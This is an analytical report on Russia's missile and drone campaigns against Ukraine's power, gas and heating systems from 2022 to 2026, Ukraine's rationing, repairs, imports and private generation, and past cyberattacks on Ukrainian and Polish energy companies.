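The last big attack of the winter, on 9 March 2023, involved 95 missiles, but most of the country had power again within hours, according to OSW's *Russia shows its frustration* (2023). British defence intelligence, quoted in Promote Ukraine's *Kyiv sums up results of most difficult heating season*, concluded that the attempt to severely degrade the power system that winter had "highly likely failed". That was fair as a judgment of the winter, but the attacks had used up much of the system's spare capacity. Russia had destroyed, damaged or occupied more than 19 of the 37 gigawatts (GW) of generating capacity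 that Ukraine had before the invasion. The occupied plants included the 6 GW Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station, Europe's largest.

### Power stations in 2024

After a pause of about a year, Russia resumed massive attacks in March 2024, this time mainly against power stations. UN human rights monitors recorded nine waves between 22 March and 31 August, in 20 of the 24 regions under government control. *The War on the Grid* (Global Rift, 2026) reports the monitors' count that the attacks destroyed about 9 GW of generating capacity, roughly half of what Ukraine needs in winter. By June, 73% of the country's thermal generating units were out of operation. Some cities had no power for 12 hours or more a day, even though it was summer.

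Russia had attacked power stations before, and by December 2022 every thermal and hydroelectric station in Ukraine had suffered some damage. Shifting the emphasis from substations to power stations made sense for an attacker who had seen the grid recover. Engineers can often reroute electricity when a substation loses a transformer, but the loss of a power station's turbines leaves them with less electricity to send.

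Russia also began to use drones in larger numbers. It fired up to 150 weapons in a single attack between March and June, and more than 230 in August. It aimed some of them at the surface equipment of underground gas storage sites in western Ukraine. DiXi Group thinks Russia wanted to scare off the European traders who kept gas there.

### Gas production in 2025

In the third campaign, from November 2024 to March 2025, Russia made its first massive strikes on gas production. Ukrainians heat their homes with this gas, and the companies that produce it pay a large share of the country's energy taxes. Russia also kept attacking the electricity system, and on 28 November 2024 its missiles and drones left more than a million customers without power.

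The strikes on gas infrastructure caused steep but short drops in production. According to OSW's *Racing against the next winter*, output temporarily fell by 40% in February 2025 and by 40–60% in early October. Over the whole year it fell by only about 7%, or 26 days' production. If the two worst strikes had caused that entire loss, and output had recovered at a steady rate each time, each recovery would have taken a little under two months. The recoveries were probably quicker, because some of the loss probably came from the more than 200 other attacks Russia made that year on Naftogaz, the state energy group. However, if output would have grown without the attacks, they caused a larger loss than 7%, and the recoveries may have been slower.

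The financial damage was greater. The net profit of Ukraine's gas producers fell by 79%, and the largest producer made a loss, most likely because it had to buy equipment and spare parts for repairs.

### Power and heat in the winter of 2025–26

The fourth campaign began in July 2025 with more attacks on gas. In late October Russia turned back to electricity and also attacked district heating systems, which pipe hot water from a central plant to many buildings. It had previously hit these mainly in towns near the front. On some days in October and December it sent more than 600 drones. Between 1 January and 24 February 2026 Russia aimed 300 missiles and more than 7,000 drones at Ukrenergo's sites, an average of five or six missiles and about 130 drones a day.

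Over the winter the attacks damaged or destroyed about 9 GW of generating capacity, more than half of what Ukraine had left. On 15 January the system could supply only about 11 GW when consumers needed about 18 GW.

DiXi Group estimates that Ukraine has lost about two-thirds of its pre-war capacity. The losses from each phase (19 GW by spring 2023, 9 GW in 2024 and 9 GW this winter) add up to 37 GW, which is all the capacity Ukraine had before the invasion. That total is misleading because the grid was still working, so much of the damage must have fallen on units that engineers had already repaired once.

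Kyiv suffered most. In January Russia made four massive attacks aimed mainly at the city and its surroundings, hitting large plants that produce both electricity and heat. Several times, about 6,000 of the city's 11,000 apartment blocks lost heating for days, affecting around 2 million people. In early February Russia destroyed the Darnytska plant, and about 1,100 blocks permanently lost their heat supply. Temperatures in many flats fell to 12°C. Workers had to drain the water from unheated buildings, and the old pipes often burst when refilled.

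Power industry sources told The Washington Times (2026) that Russia's strategy was to attack both the power stations in or near big cities and the large substations that connect those cities to the national grid. A big city usually has only a few of these substations. If it loses them as well as its own power stations, the smaller lines that remain cannot carry enough electricity for homes, heating and water pumps. In western Ukraine, Russia used the same approach against the lines that carry imported electricity.

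A weakened grid can also fail without a direct hit. On 31 January, cascading outages spread across seven regions and into Moldova. OSW blames such failures on both the attacks and the exceptionally cold winter. When power returns to a cold city, people turn on heaters and charge batteries at the same time, and the surge in demand can break equipment that the attacks left intact. Frequently switching equipment on and off also wears it out.

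In 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for four senior Russians on charges of war crimes and crimes against humanity over the first winter's strikes. Two were commanders (*Statement by Prosecutor Karim A.A. Khan KC*), and the other two were the defence minister and chief of the general staff at the time (ICC, *Situation in Ukraine*, 2024). In October 2026 a UN commission of inquiry found that Russian authorities had committed crimes against humanity under a state policy of depriving civilians of electricity and causing suffering (United Nations in Ukraine, *Russian authorities committed crimes against humanity through attacks on Ukraine’s energy infrastructure*, 2026).

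### Repeat strikes in autumn 2026

In spring 2026 OSW warned that Russia might hold back and then strike repaired sites in the autumn, too late for engineers to fix them again before winter. Russia did intensify its attacks that autumn. On 13 October it badly damaged 26 energy sites and left at least 600,000 people without power. The head of Ukrenergo called the attack one of the largest on the company's facilities since the invasion. Another 600,000 people lost power in the Dnipropetrovsk region in early November, according to RFE/RL's *Russian Strikes On Energy Targets Leave 600,000 Ukrainians Without Electricity*.

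According to ABC News' *Russian attacks on Ukraine's energy grid intensify ahead of winter* (2026), Ukraine's energy ministry counted more than 1,000 strikes between September and late November, many of them on substations that serve several regions. The Ukrainian news report *За перші три дні зими Росія понад 40 разів цілеспрямовано била* (Kostenko, 2026) gives a figure of more than 40 for the first three days of December. Both figures work out at about 12 or 13 strikes a day, compared with an average of four a day over the first four years of the war, for which the ministry counted nearly 6,000 attacks. If the ministry defined an attack in the same way throughout, the pace had tripled.

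Russia now often struck again before repairs were complete, according to *Russia is trying to break Ukraine's power grid before winter* (Mukhina, 2026). Denys Shmyhal, the energy minister, said that Russia was aiming second strikes at repair crews. On one day in early December, attacks killed three energy workers and wounded ten. A Ukrainian member of parliament had already counted 98 dead power engineers by February 2023, according to *Russia fired 700 missiles and drones at Ukraine's power system* (Euromaidan Press, 2023).

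A minister in Kyiv cannot know what orders Russian crews receive, so cannot tell whether a second strike was meant for the repair workers or for the transformer they were mending. Either way, killing or wounding engineers also slows repairs at other sites.

In November energy workers restored power to almost 15 million customers. That total probably counts many customers more than once, so it reflects how often the power went out as well as how quickly it was restored. By 4 December, according to *Fix it, get hit again* (Vivdych, 2026), Ukrenergo had extended round-the-clock restrictions to most regions.

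### Better targeting or more weapons?

Experts disagree about why the attacks became more destructive. The industry sources who described a two-pronged strategy pointed to Russia's choice of targets. Oleksandr Kharchenko, who runs an energy research centre in Kyiv, told The Washington Times in January 2026 that volume mattered more. He said Russia was attacking the same facilities as before, but 18 missiles in one wave had never before reached their targets. This is wrong for the country as a whole, since by the General Staff's figures 39 missiles got through on 10 October 2022 and 21 on 15 November. Kharchenko may have meant ballistic missiles, or attacks on Kyiv alone.

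DiXi Group's figures support the argument about volume. From 2022 to 2024 Russia used about 2,800 missiles and drones in massive attacks, and in 2024 alone it destroyed about 9 GW of capacity. In 2025 and early 2026 it used about 12,800 and disabled a similar amount of capacity, along with gas and heating plants. Russia was therefore using several times as many weapons for each gigawatt lost. But drones carry less explosive than missiles, and many of the weapons were aimed at substations or gas facilities, where damage isn't counted as lost generating capacity. The increase therefore doesn't mean that Russia's targeting had become worse.

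The combination of targets suggests that Russia was learning. Hitting a city's power stations and its links to the grid in the same campaign makes it harder for the city to use one to make up for the loss of the other, and attacks on import lines make sense only against a country that has come to rely on imports. If so, Russia learned slowly. It took about a year and a half to shift its main effort from substations to power stations, and three years to attack district heating in big cities on a large scale. Some of these changes may also have had other causes, such as the weapons available or where air defences were weak.

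### What limited the attacks

At first, Russia's main limit seemed to be its supply of missiles. In December 2022 the head of Ukrainian military intelligence said Russia had enough for two or three more mass attacks. This was too optimistic, and OSW noted that Ukrainian officials had been predicting an imminent shortage for months. Large attacks did become rare after early March 2023, which would be consistent with a shortage. Russia later made up much of the difference with drones. In early 2026 it sent more than 20 drones at Ukrenergo's sites for every missile.

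Most drones carry too little explosive to destroy a large facility, and engineers can usually repair the damage within about 12 hours. Ballistic missiles can wreck equipment that takes weeks or longer to replace. By the repair formula, holding a site's average output at 50% requires two effective hits a day if the damage takes 12 hours to repair, but only one every three weeks if it takes three weeks. By this rough estimate, one effective missile hit reduces a site's output as much as 42 effective drone hits.

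Drones are more useful to the attacker when they arrive with missiles, because they give air defences too many targets. The head of DTEK, a large Ukrainian energy company, said that in January 2026 Russia had attacked one of its power stations with five ballistic missiles and 26 drones, and that none of Ukraine's defence systems could cope with an attack that intense.

Air defence has limited the damage throughout, but it depends on scarce weapons. Ukraine can shoot down drones with machine guns, fighter aircraft and other drones. Its only defence against ballistic missiles is the American Patriot system, and in four years it had received about 650 of the interceptors that can stop them. In the first two weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, armed forces in the Middle East fired more of these interceptors than manufacturers can make in a year.

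Retaliation has not stopped the attacks either. By November 2026 Ukrainian strikes had disabled more than half of Russia's oil-refining capacity, according to President Zelenskyy, but Russia kept bombing the grid. On 6 December he said that Russia was preparing more strikes meant to cause a blackout (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Zelenskyy warns Russia is preparing new strikes to plunge Ukraine into blackout*, 2026).

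Russia has shown the clearest restraint towards nuclear power stations. In the winter of 2025–26 it struck virtually every Ukrainian power station except the nuclear ones. It may have feared spreading radiation to its own territory or drawing other countries into the war, but its reasons are unknown. It did attack the substations that carry nuclear power to the grid. In at least seven attacks since July 2025, emergency systems forced reactors to reduce output or shut down. Reactors need outside electricity for cooling even when they are not running, so these strikes increase the risk of a nuclear accident.

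## Ukraine, 2022–26: how the country kept power and heat running

In the coldest weeks of January 2026, Ukraine could generate about 12 gigawatts (GW) of electricity, while demand reached about 18 GW. The grid kept working because its operators cut power to customers on a schedule, crews patched damaged plants, neighbouring countries sent electricity, and shops and households ran their own generators. Heating was harder to protect, and in parts of Kyiv it failed for weeks.

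### Rationing

A grid stores very little electricity, so power stations must produce as much as customers are using at every moment. If demand exceeds supply, the generators slow down, and protective equipment disconnects them to prevent damage. Each disconnection worsens the shortage, and the whole system can collapse within minutes. Operators prevent this by cutting off enough customers to bring demand down to supply.

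Ukraine rations electricity mainly through hourly schedules that disconnect groups of customers in turn. On 6 December 2026, most regions had schedules around the clock, with one to three groups off at a time and separate limits on industry, according to h.ua's *6 грудня в більшості областей запровадять цілодобові відключення електроенергії* (2026). In a region with six equal groups, each group would lose power for four hours a day if one were off at a time, and for twelve if three were. People who know the hours in advance can plan cooking, battery charging and machine use around them, which they can't do with a sudden outage of the same length.

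The Kyiv Post reported that at the height of the 2025–26 attacks, most customers had no power for 8–12 hours a day, and some districts of Kyiv and Kharkiv had none for 24–36 hours at a stretch. Damaged lines made it impossible to share the shortage evenly. Officials had promised at least 18 hours of electricity a day to Kyiv buildings that had lost their heating, but in early February some homes in the two worst-hit districts got only 6–8 hours, according to ZN.UA's *Cold Winter 2026. Can Ukraine Withstand New Attacks on Energy System?* (2026). Meanwhile, western regions such as Lviv had very few scheduled outages, because the damaged high-voltage lines could not carry their surplus east.

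Rationing also wears out equipment, because it requires frequent switching. It protects the grid only against a shortage of power. Ice brought down several pylons in the Kyiv region that winter, and an energy expert told ZN.UA that weather or a technical fault could still set off cascading outages like those of 31 January.

### Repair

Between October 2025 and early March 2026, Russia damaged more than 9 GW of generating capacity, and engineers partly restored 3.5 GW of it, according to the Ministry of Energy of Ukraine (2026). A partly restored power station may have only one boiler working and produce a fraction of its former output.

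More than 50,000 energy and heating workers took part in repairs across the country. Kyiv Post's *Let There Be Light* describes crews making emergency repairs after each attack, taking equipment from other power plants, and searching Europe for transformers and turbines. Using second-hand equipment let them avoid waiting two years or more for a new large transformer. Iraqi engineers also stripped wrecked stations for parts in 1991, but because of sanctions they had no other source when those parts ran out.

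Over the period covered by the ministry's report, Ukraine's foreign partners delivered 1,713 tonnes of equipment to special warehouses, which sent out 3,336 tonnes to energy companies. If donations were the warehouses' only source of new equipment, about 1,600 tonnes, or nearly half of what they sent out, came from earlier stock. In that case, another such winter would require either larger deliveries or well-stocked warehouses at the start.

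Over a longer period, repair was much slower than destruction. The International Energy Agency's *Ukraine's Energy Security* (2025) puts available capacity, not counting wind and solar, at 12 GW after the attacks of spring 2024. Engineers had added 3 GW by the following winter, and the energy ministry expected a total of 17.6 GW by October 2025. That would be a gain of 5.6 GW in about 16 months, or 0.35 GW a month, including some newly built plants. The next campaign damaged 9 GW in five months, or 1.8 GW a month, about five times as fast. Ukraine could regain capacity only because Russia attacked power stations less between its main campaigns, and it could quickly lose that capacity again. Russia destroyed the Trypilska power station near Kyiv in spring 2024, engineers rebuilt it, and 19 drones severely damaged it in September 2025, just before the heating season.

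Some of the claims about the speed of recovery are hard to believe. Kyiv Post, citing the energy company DTEK, reported that Ukraine's generating capacity fell to 23% of normal in early February and was back at 73% by 24 February. If "normal" means the 17.6 GW expected before the winter, 23% is about 4 GW, well below the 7.7 GW that the nuclear stations alone can produce. If it means the 38 GW that Ukraine had before the invasion, 73% is about 28 GW, far more than anyone else reports. The figures may describe a brief low point or only some of the power stations. DTEK's statement that 97% of the damage was "repaired or under repair" doesn't help much in judging the recovery either, because it counts plants where work has just begun.

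Repairs also took longer as the winter went on. ZN.UA blamed the cold, the danger of new strikes, exhaustion and a shortage of some components. At Leuna, too, repair times lengthened as the attacks continued.

### Protecting substations

Ukraine built concrete structures around transformers and other substation equipment. An energy specialist writing for the Kennan Institute in early 2025 judged them effective, and energy workers told Kyiv Post a year later that they had helped. This is plausible for drones, whose warheads weigh 50–100 kg. Missiles carry 500–1,000 kg, and a wall that stops fragments may not survive a direct hit. A turbine hall is far too big to enclose this way, so power stations remain exposed to missiles.

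It is hard to tell how much damage the concrete prevented, because Ukraine keeps detailed information on its energy system secret under martial law and outsiders cannot compare hits on protected and unprotected transformers. The work was also late. ZN.UA complained in February 2026 that officials had not finished the structures before winter and could not do so within weeks or even months. Kyiv Post reported that the construction programme was linked to the biggest corruption scandal of Zelenskyy's presidency.

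Meanwhile, air defence had to protect whatever concrete could not. Hennadii Riabtsev, a Ukrainian energy expert, told ZN.UA that defenders were short of interceptors on 9 January and shot down only two of 18 missiles. On 20 January, with new supplies, they shot down 14 of 18. If each missile that got through did similar damage, the new supplies cut the damage by three-quarters.

### Imports from the European grid

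Ukraine connected its grid to the European one in March 2022, weeks after the invasion began. The two grids had to run at the same frequency and in phase before power could flow freely between them. Since then, Ukraine has been able to buy electricity from power stations that Russia cannot bomb without attacking a member of the EU. The limit on imports rose from 1.7 GW to 2.1 GW in December 2024 and had reached 2.45 GW by March 2026.

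Ukraine could quickly draw on the connection as a reserve. In September 2025 the country was still exporting more electricity than it imported. After the October strikes it became a net importer, and imports rose from 415,000 megawatt-hours in November to 1.26 million in February 2026, according to OSW. February's imports averaged about 1.9 GW, more than three-quarters of the limit, and on some days imports came close to the limit.

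OSW estimates that imports covered about 20% of Ukraine's consumption over the winter, but that share probably applies only to the peak in February. Ukraine imported almost 900,000 megawatt-hours in January, an average of 1.2 GW. If that had been 20% of consumption, the country would have used only about 6 GW on average, less than its nuclear stations can produce. Even in February, a 20% share would mean average consumption of only about 9.4 GW. Imports covered so much of consumption partly because rationing had reduced it.

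The extra power did not always reach those who needed it most, because it entered from the west, where supply was already better, and damaged substations kept much of it from reaching Kyiv and the east. Price caps can also limit imports. If the legal maximum in Ukraine is below the evening price in Hungary, traders have no reason to send power across the border. In November 2026 the IEA recommended that Ukraine set its caps high enough to attract imports during hours of shortage, as reported in РБК-Україна's *МЕА рекомендує Україні встановити прайс-кепи на певному рівні* (2026).

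Importing electricity also gave other governments some leverage over Ukraine. Hungary supplied nearly half of February's imports and Slovakia another 18%, and both threatened to stop exports unless Russian oil flowed through Ukraine again. Neither stopped them, though Slovakia ended an agreement on emergency supplies. Ukraine plans to add 1.5 GW of connections with Romania, Poland and Slovakia over two years, which would make it harder for any one neighbour to use such a threat.

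### Small plants, private generators and their fuel

Decentralised generation means producing electricity in many small units near the people who use it. The IEA points out that wind turbines and small gas plants are more complicated and costly for Russia to attack than large power stations. An attacker has to find more targets, and each hit removes less power.

Ukraine added about 900 megawatts (MW) of such capacity over the winter, according to the energy ministry. Of this, 400 MW came from gas-fired units, including some that also produce heat. In September 2025 DTEK opened batteries at six sites that can together supply 200 MW for two hours. These additions were small compared with the 9 GW that Russia damaged, and much of the available equipment wasn't running. Riabtsev estimated that about 80% of the donated generating equipment was still in boxes and containers. That was one expert's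 figure, but Yuliia Svyrydenko, the prime minister at the time, also said that finished units were standing idle. Where equipment sat unused, the bottleneck was installing and connecting it.

Private generators made a much larger contribution. DTEK estimated that small generators, solar panels, wind turbines and batteries supplied as much as 5–6 GW, which it called 20–25% of the country's winter demand. These figures are inconsistent, since 5–6 GW is 28–36% of a demand of 16.5–18 GW. The estimate also counts batteries, which only return, with some losses, the electricity people stored in them when the grid was on.

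Fuel imports allow a rough check of DTEK's estimate. In February 2026 Ukraine imported 756,000 tonnes of petrol and diesel, almost 50% more than a year earlier. OSW thinks generators were the main reason for the winter's increase. A good diesel generator produces about four kilowatt-hours from each kilogram of fuel, so the extra 250,000 tonnes could have produced about one million megawatt-hours, nearly as much as Ukraine imported through its power lines that month. This averages 1.5 GW over the month, or 3–4.5 GW if the generators ran only during outages of 8–12 hours a day. The true figure may be lower, because small petrol generators use more fuel per kilowatt-hour and traders may have stored some of the extra fuel. DTEK's estimate is therefore believable as a maximum during outages, when gas units and batteries were also running, but not as a steady supply.

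All this depended on imported fuel. Russia badly damaged Ukraine's only working refinery, at Kremenchuk, in April 2022 and kept attacking it until it probably closed for good in June 2025. It also destroyed fuel depots across the country, which prevented Ukraine from building large reserves. Fuel traders had found new suppliers and routes by the end of 2022. In 2025 they imported 8.2 million tonnes. The largest supplier, the Polish company Orlen, provided only 28% of this, from its refineries in Poland and Lithuania. Having many suppliers protected Ukraine against the loss of any one, but not against a rise in world prices. Diesel prices in Ukraine rose 35% during the first weeks of the war with Iran in March 2026.

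### A rough winter balance

Ukraine could generate about 12 GW, but peak demand was about 16.5 GW at around freezing and 18 GW at −20°C. Vladyslav Mikhnych, an analyst at the think tank Green Deal Ukraina, gave these figures to Léry Moffat for *Chart of the week*. The table adds imports of 2 GW to 2.45 GW, the import limit. The last row shows the result if domestic supply was only 10 GW.

| Gigawatts at peak hours | Around 0°C | Around −20°C |
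|---|---|---|
| Demand | 16.5 | 18 |
| Domestic supply | 12 | 12 |
| Deficit before imports | 4.5 | 6 |
| Imports | 2–2.45 | 2–2.45 |
| Deficit after imports | 2–2.5 | 3.5–4 |
| Deficit after imports, if domestic supply was 10 GW | 4–4.5 | 5.5–6 |

The lower figure for domestic supply has some support. Energy minister Shmyhal put it at less than 10 GW after the winter's strikes, according to *Ukraine’s Energy System Survived Winter, but the Political Risks Are Still Ahead*. Before the worst attacks, DiXi Group's *WINTER OUTLOOK 2025. Electricity* forecast 12.1 GW in its most likely scenario, but that total seems to include about 2 GW of imports. The often-quoted deficit of 4–6 GW may therefore be the gap before or after imports, depending on whose estimate of supply is right.

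The length of the outages fits the lower estimate, 10 GW, better. The grid would have failed to meet 12–22% of peak demand with 12 GW of domestic supply, and 25–33% with 10 GW. Most customers had no power for 8–12 hours a day, a third to a half of the time. That share should be somewhat larger than the national shortfall anyway, because operators try to spare hospitals, waterworks and other essential users, which means larger cuts for everyone else. Damaged local networks also cut off people the country had enough electricity to supply.

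Private generators mostly served their owners, often while the grid was off, so DTEK's figure of 5–6 GW for private generation should not be subtracted from the remaining deficit. A shop's generator kept its freezers and tills running but did not power the flat next door. If the full 5–6 GW had been available all the time, it would have closed the gap on most days, and few people would have gone without power.

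By the second week of March the deficit had fallen to about 1 GW, and outages lasted at most four hours a day. Repairs were part of the reason, but warmer weather also helped a great deal. By Mikhnych's figures, demand falls by 1.5 GW when the temperature rises from −20°C to 0°C, and daytime temperatures in Kyiv had reached 12°C. Longer days also brought more solar power.

### Why heating failed

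Most apartment blocks in Ukraine's large cities get their heat as hot water from a central plant. The water cools on the way, so a plant can serve only its own part of the city. When a power station fails, operators can bring in electricity from another region or from Hungary, but they can't bring in hot water that way. A block usually has no second supply of heat.

Troieshchyna, a district of Kyiv with nearly 300,000 people, had no heating from mid-January to mid-February 2026, when temperatures fell to −15°C. Ballistic missiles hit Kharkiv's largest heating plant and cut off heat to almost 100,000 families. The damage built up over several years. By the end of 2024, Russia had already attacked at least 18 combined heat and power plants, more than 800 boiler houses and 354 km of heating pipes, according to the IEA.

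Repairs sometimes lasted only days. Some buildings in Kyiv got their heating back on 31 January or 1 February after several weeks without it, then lost it again in the attack on the night of 3 February. Each interruption could also damage the buildings, because drained pipes sometimes burst when they were refilled and flooded the flats below.

People turned to electric heaters, which moved the heating load to a grid that was already short of power. DiXi Group had expected electric heating to push up demand in a very cold winter. Some towns installed small boilers or brought back boiler houses from the 1930s–50s. One homeowners' association obtained a 50-kilowatt generator from a Polish foundation, enough to power its 16-storey building, which had been without electricity, heat and water. Riabtsev, who described this case, called such cases isolated.

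Having enough gas doesn't guarantee heat. Ukraine's gas stores were 16% full in mid-March 2026, up from 3.5% a year earlier, partly because destroyed heating plants had stopped burning gas. In November, Дунина (2026) reported in *Газа хватит, а тепла — нет* that Ukrainians might go cold even with enough gas in store.

### Morale and the cost to the economy

Ukrainians' opposition to territorial concessions changed little after Russia's mass strikes began in October 2022. In September, 87% told the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology that they rejected any concessions, even if the war lasted longer, and in December 85% did. The two-point difference could be chance. The polls show no sign that the strikes strengthened Ukrainians' will to resist, as bombing civilians is often said to do, but there was little room for the figure to rise above 87%. Ukraine's recapture of Kherson in November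 may also have offset some of the strain.

The polls from 2022 don't show what people thought after three more years of war. The claim that society held firm in the winter of 2025–26 rests largely on statements by officials. Kyrylo Budanov, the head of the president's office, said that there had been no mass protests over the blackouts and that people knew Russian missiles were the cause. The absence of protests is evidence that Russia didn't get the unrest it wanted. But martial law restricts public gatherings, and people can want the war to end without blaming their own government for power cuts. The Germans interviewed in 1945 had also kept working long after most of them stopped believing in victory.

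Surveys taken inside Ukraine miss the people who left because of hardship. The country's workforce has shrunk by about a quarter since 2021 through emigration and mobilisation, according to Euromaidan Press' *Lights on, economy limping* (2026). Cold and darkness probably contributed to the emigration, but the figure doesn't separate their effect from that of fear of bombs, lost jobs or occupation.

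The economic damage is clearer. Ukraine's economy grew by only 1.8% in 2025, less than most forecasters had expected, and industrial output fell by 2.4%. The Centre for Economic Strategy, a Ukrainian think tank, blamed the weak growth on attacks on the energy system. The iron ore producer Ferrexpo, whose plants ran short of power, cut its output by 47%. Livestock farms lost production when blackouts stopped ventilation and refrigeration. Companies also pay more for electricity because they have to import it or run their own generators.

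The World Bank, the European Commission, the United Nations and the Ukrainian government jointly estimated the direct damage to the energy sector at close to $25 billion and the cost of rebuilding it at nearly $91 billion. The rebuilding estimate had grown by 21% in a year. Neither figure includes all the output firms lost during outages, so the total cost is higher.

Ukraine's national output in 2025 was still 79% of its 2021 level, and its arms industry had grown about fiftyfold since 2022, according to an estimate from the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, cited by Euromaidan Press. As in wartime Germany, civilians and civilian industry bore much of the loss while arms production grew.

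### Readiness for the winter of 2026–27

Ukraine had about seven months to prepare. *Lessons from last winter* (Stubbe, Usenko and colleagues, 2026) proposed ten measures that the country could carry out within six to eight months, but warned that many others would take longer. In March the energy minister planned to repair or rebuild 4 GW of generating capacity and add 1.5 GW of small plants. By June the ministry aimed to restore 6.2 of the 9 GW lost (Delo.ua, *Україна має відновити 6,2 ГВт пошкодженої генерації до початку опалювального сезону*).

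Russia kept attacking through the summer. In August the minister put total capacity at 12 GW, and the deficit was already 5–6 GW (Aris 2026, *Russia will try and destroy the rest of Ukraine's power generation capacity*). The regions had drawn up "resilience plans" to keep heat, water and sewage services working during attacks, at an estimated cost of €5 billion. On 1 September these plans were only 47% complete (Helme 2026, *Russia keeps striking Ukraine’s energy system*).

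Officials were more confident. DTEK's chief executive expected the system to be better prepared than the year before (Kyiv Post, *Ukraine’s Energy Infrastructure Better Prepared for Winter, DTEK CEO Says*, 2026), and the new prime minister, Serhii Koretskyi, said the same in late September (NV, *Ukraine meets winter better prepared than last year*, 2026). They may have been right about repairs and stocks at the time, but by late October Russia's massed attacks had worsened the winter forecasts (LB.ua, *Уже без оптимістичного сценарію. Російські масовані атаки погіршили прогнози на зиму*, 2026). In November, *Рекорды есть, стабильности нет* (Бондаренко, 2026) reported that the share of renewable power had risen by 16%, but that a former head of Ukrenergo considered the programme to add generation a failure in practice. Solar panels produce nothing on a winter evening, when demand is highest.

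DiXi Group's forecasts show how much Ukraine's power supply had deteriorated. Before the winter of 2025–26, the group projected an evening deficit of 1.5 GW and about a 20% chance of a shortage at any given time if there were no new attacks. For 2026–27, it expects shortages until the end of March even if Russia makes no more major attacks. According to Izvestia Ukraine's *Погодинні відключення світла в Україні триватимуть до кінця березня 2027 року* (2026), the deficit could reach 6.7 GW at peak hours and last for more than two-thirds of the winter, leaving 11–12% of demand unmet.

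## Cyberattacks on power grids and companies, 2015–25

In December 2015, almost seven years before Russia began its mass missile attacks on Ukraine's power grid, Russian hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers. Engineers restored power within six hours. The known cyberattacks on the Ukrainian and Polish grids since then have done even less harm to customers. Attacks on companies have done much more harm. In 2017 malicious software called NotPetya cost businesses around the world billions of dollars, and in 2023 hackers shut down Ukraine's largest mobile phone network for days.

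### The blackouts of 2015 and 2016

On 23 December 2015, hackers struck three regional electricity companies in Ukraine within 30 minutes of each other, according to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. The attacks cut power to 225,000 customers. A customer is usually a household or business with its own meter, so more than 225,000 people lost power. SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) reports that one company lost 30 substations for three hours, and some areas waited up to six hours for power to return.

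The companies restored supply through manual operation, which means running equipment by hand on site when remote or computer control is lost. This worked because the hackers had disconnected the substations without wrecking their transformers. The control systems took far longer to recover because the hackers had erased data and permanently disabled some communications devices. When the alert came out two months later, all three companies were still working under constraints. If they had been attacked again in those weeks, they would have had less equipment to lose but also fewer ways to see what was happening on their networks.

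Hackers spent about 19 months preparing the December 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, according to Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), a study of five Russian cyber operations against Ukraine. They first sent deceptive emails to power company staff in May 2014, then spent most of the time learning how the control systems worked. The companies discovered the intrusion months before the blackout but did nothing about it. The attack interrupted about 0.015% of Ukraine's electricity consumption for one day, and few Ukrainian news outlets covered it.

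The same group struck again just before midnight on 17 December 2016, this time at a high-voltage substation near Kyiv. The substation lost about 203 megawatts, which Maschmeyer roughly estimates would supply up to 600,000 Ukrainian households. His figure is based on average consumption and doesn't count the people who actually lost power. Ukrenergo, which had learned from the first attack, quickly switched to manual operation and restored full power in 75 minutes.

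The second attack took another year to prepare and came 31 months after the first emails. In theory, its software could have damaged protective equipment and caused outages lasting a few days, but that part failed because the hackers had made a basic mistake.

In 2020 American prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over these and other attacks (U.S. Department of Justice, *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment of Destructive Malware*, 2020). Security researchers call the group Sandworm.

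Other countries might find manual operation harder. Knake's *A Cyberattack on the U.S. Power Grid* (2017) said that most experts thought the American grid too complex to switch easily to manual operation, and that some newer equipment might have no manual controls. It recommended that regulators require utilities to keep manual controls and practise using them every year. Utilities with manual controls also need enough trained people to reach every site. Crews can reach 30 substations in an evening, but reaching several thousand would take much longer.

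### Ukraine after the full-scale invasion

In April 2022 Ukraine's computer emergency team announced that it had stopped an attack on a regional energy company. The hackers had entered the company's network by February and set their software to cut the power on 8 April. A Ukrainian official said that 2 million people would have lost electricity. Nobody can verify that figure because the blackout did not happen, and officials had reason to stress the danger.

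Sandworm had more success on 10 October 2022, the day Russia began its mass missile attacks on the grid. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, later reported that the group had cut power at a Ukrainian substation about four months after breaking in. Mandiant did not publish how many customers lost power or for how long. Missiles cut power across half the country that day, so it is hard to see what the hackers added.

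On 12 December 2023 hackers disabled the network of Kyivstar, which served about 24 million mobile customers, more than half of Ukraine's population. Illia Vitiuk, then head of cybersecurity at Ukraine's security service, said the hackers had been inside the network since at least May and had wiped thousands of virtual servers and computers. Kyivstar began to restore calls the next day and had all services running again by 20 December.

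Kyivstar could not restore service by hand, as engineers can on a power grid by closing a switch, because the hackers had destroyed the software that ran the network. Many customers instead bought SIM cards from rival operators or used a second one they already had. Some services were harder to replace at short notice, and air-raid warnings failed in several places. Vitiuk said the outage had little effect on the armed forces because they did not depend on the public network in the same way. That is plausible, but a security official would have been unlikely to admit serious military disruption during a war.

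### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and severe cold, hackers attacked more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms and a large plant that supplied heat to almost half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction.

At the wind and solar farms, the hackers disabled the controllers that connected the sites to the grid operator. The operator lost remote control, but the farms kept generating. CERT Polska found that even losing all 30 would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time. At the large heating plant, security software stopped the hackers from erasing data, and the heat stayed on. Intruders had been active in the plant's network between March and July, and again late in the year. If they were the same people,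 they had spent about nine months on the attack.

A smaller heating plant, serving about 50,000 residents, came closer to an outage. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, the hackers reached its network on 18 December. They attacked at about 7:00 on the 29th, stopping a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment system. Staff began repairs at about 7:30, while the hackers were still in the network. They reset the controllers and reloaded the plant's own software from backups, and no customer lost heat or electricity.

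Maintenance was under way that day, so the plant first assumed that a contractor had made a mistake and reported the stoppage only for information. CERT Polska investigated because it knew about the other attacks. It took more than three months to work out what had happened and published its findings in August 2026. Other attacks have probably been mistaken for technical faults. Since a long blackout would prompt a thorough investigation, these unrecognised attacks are more likely to be small failures than large successes.

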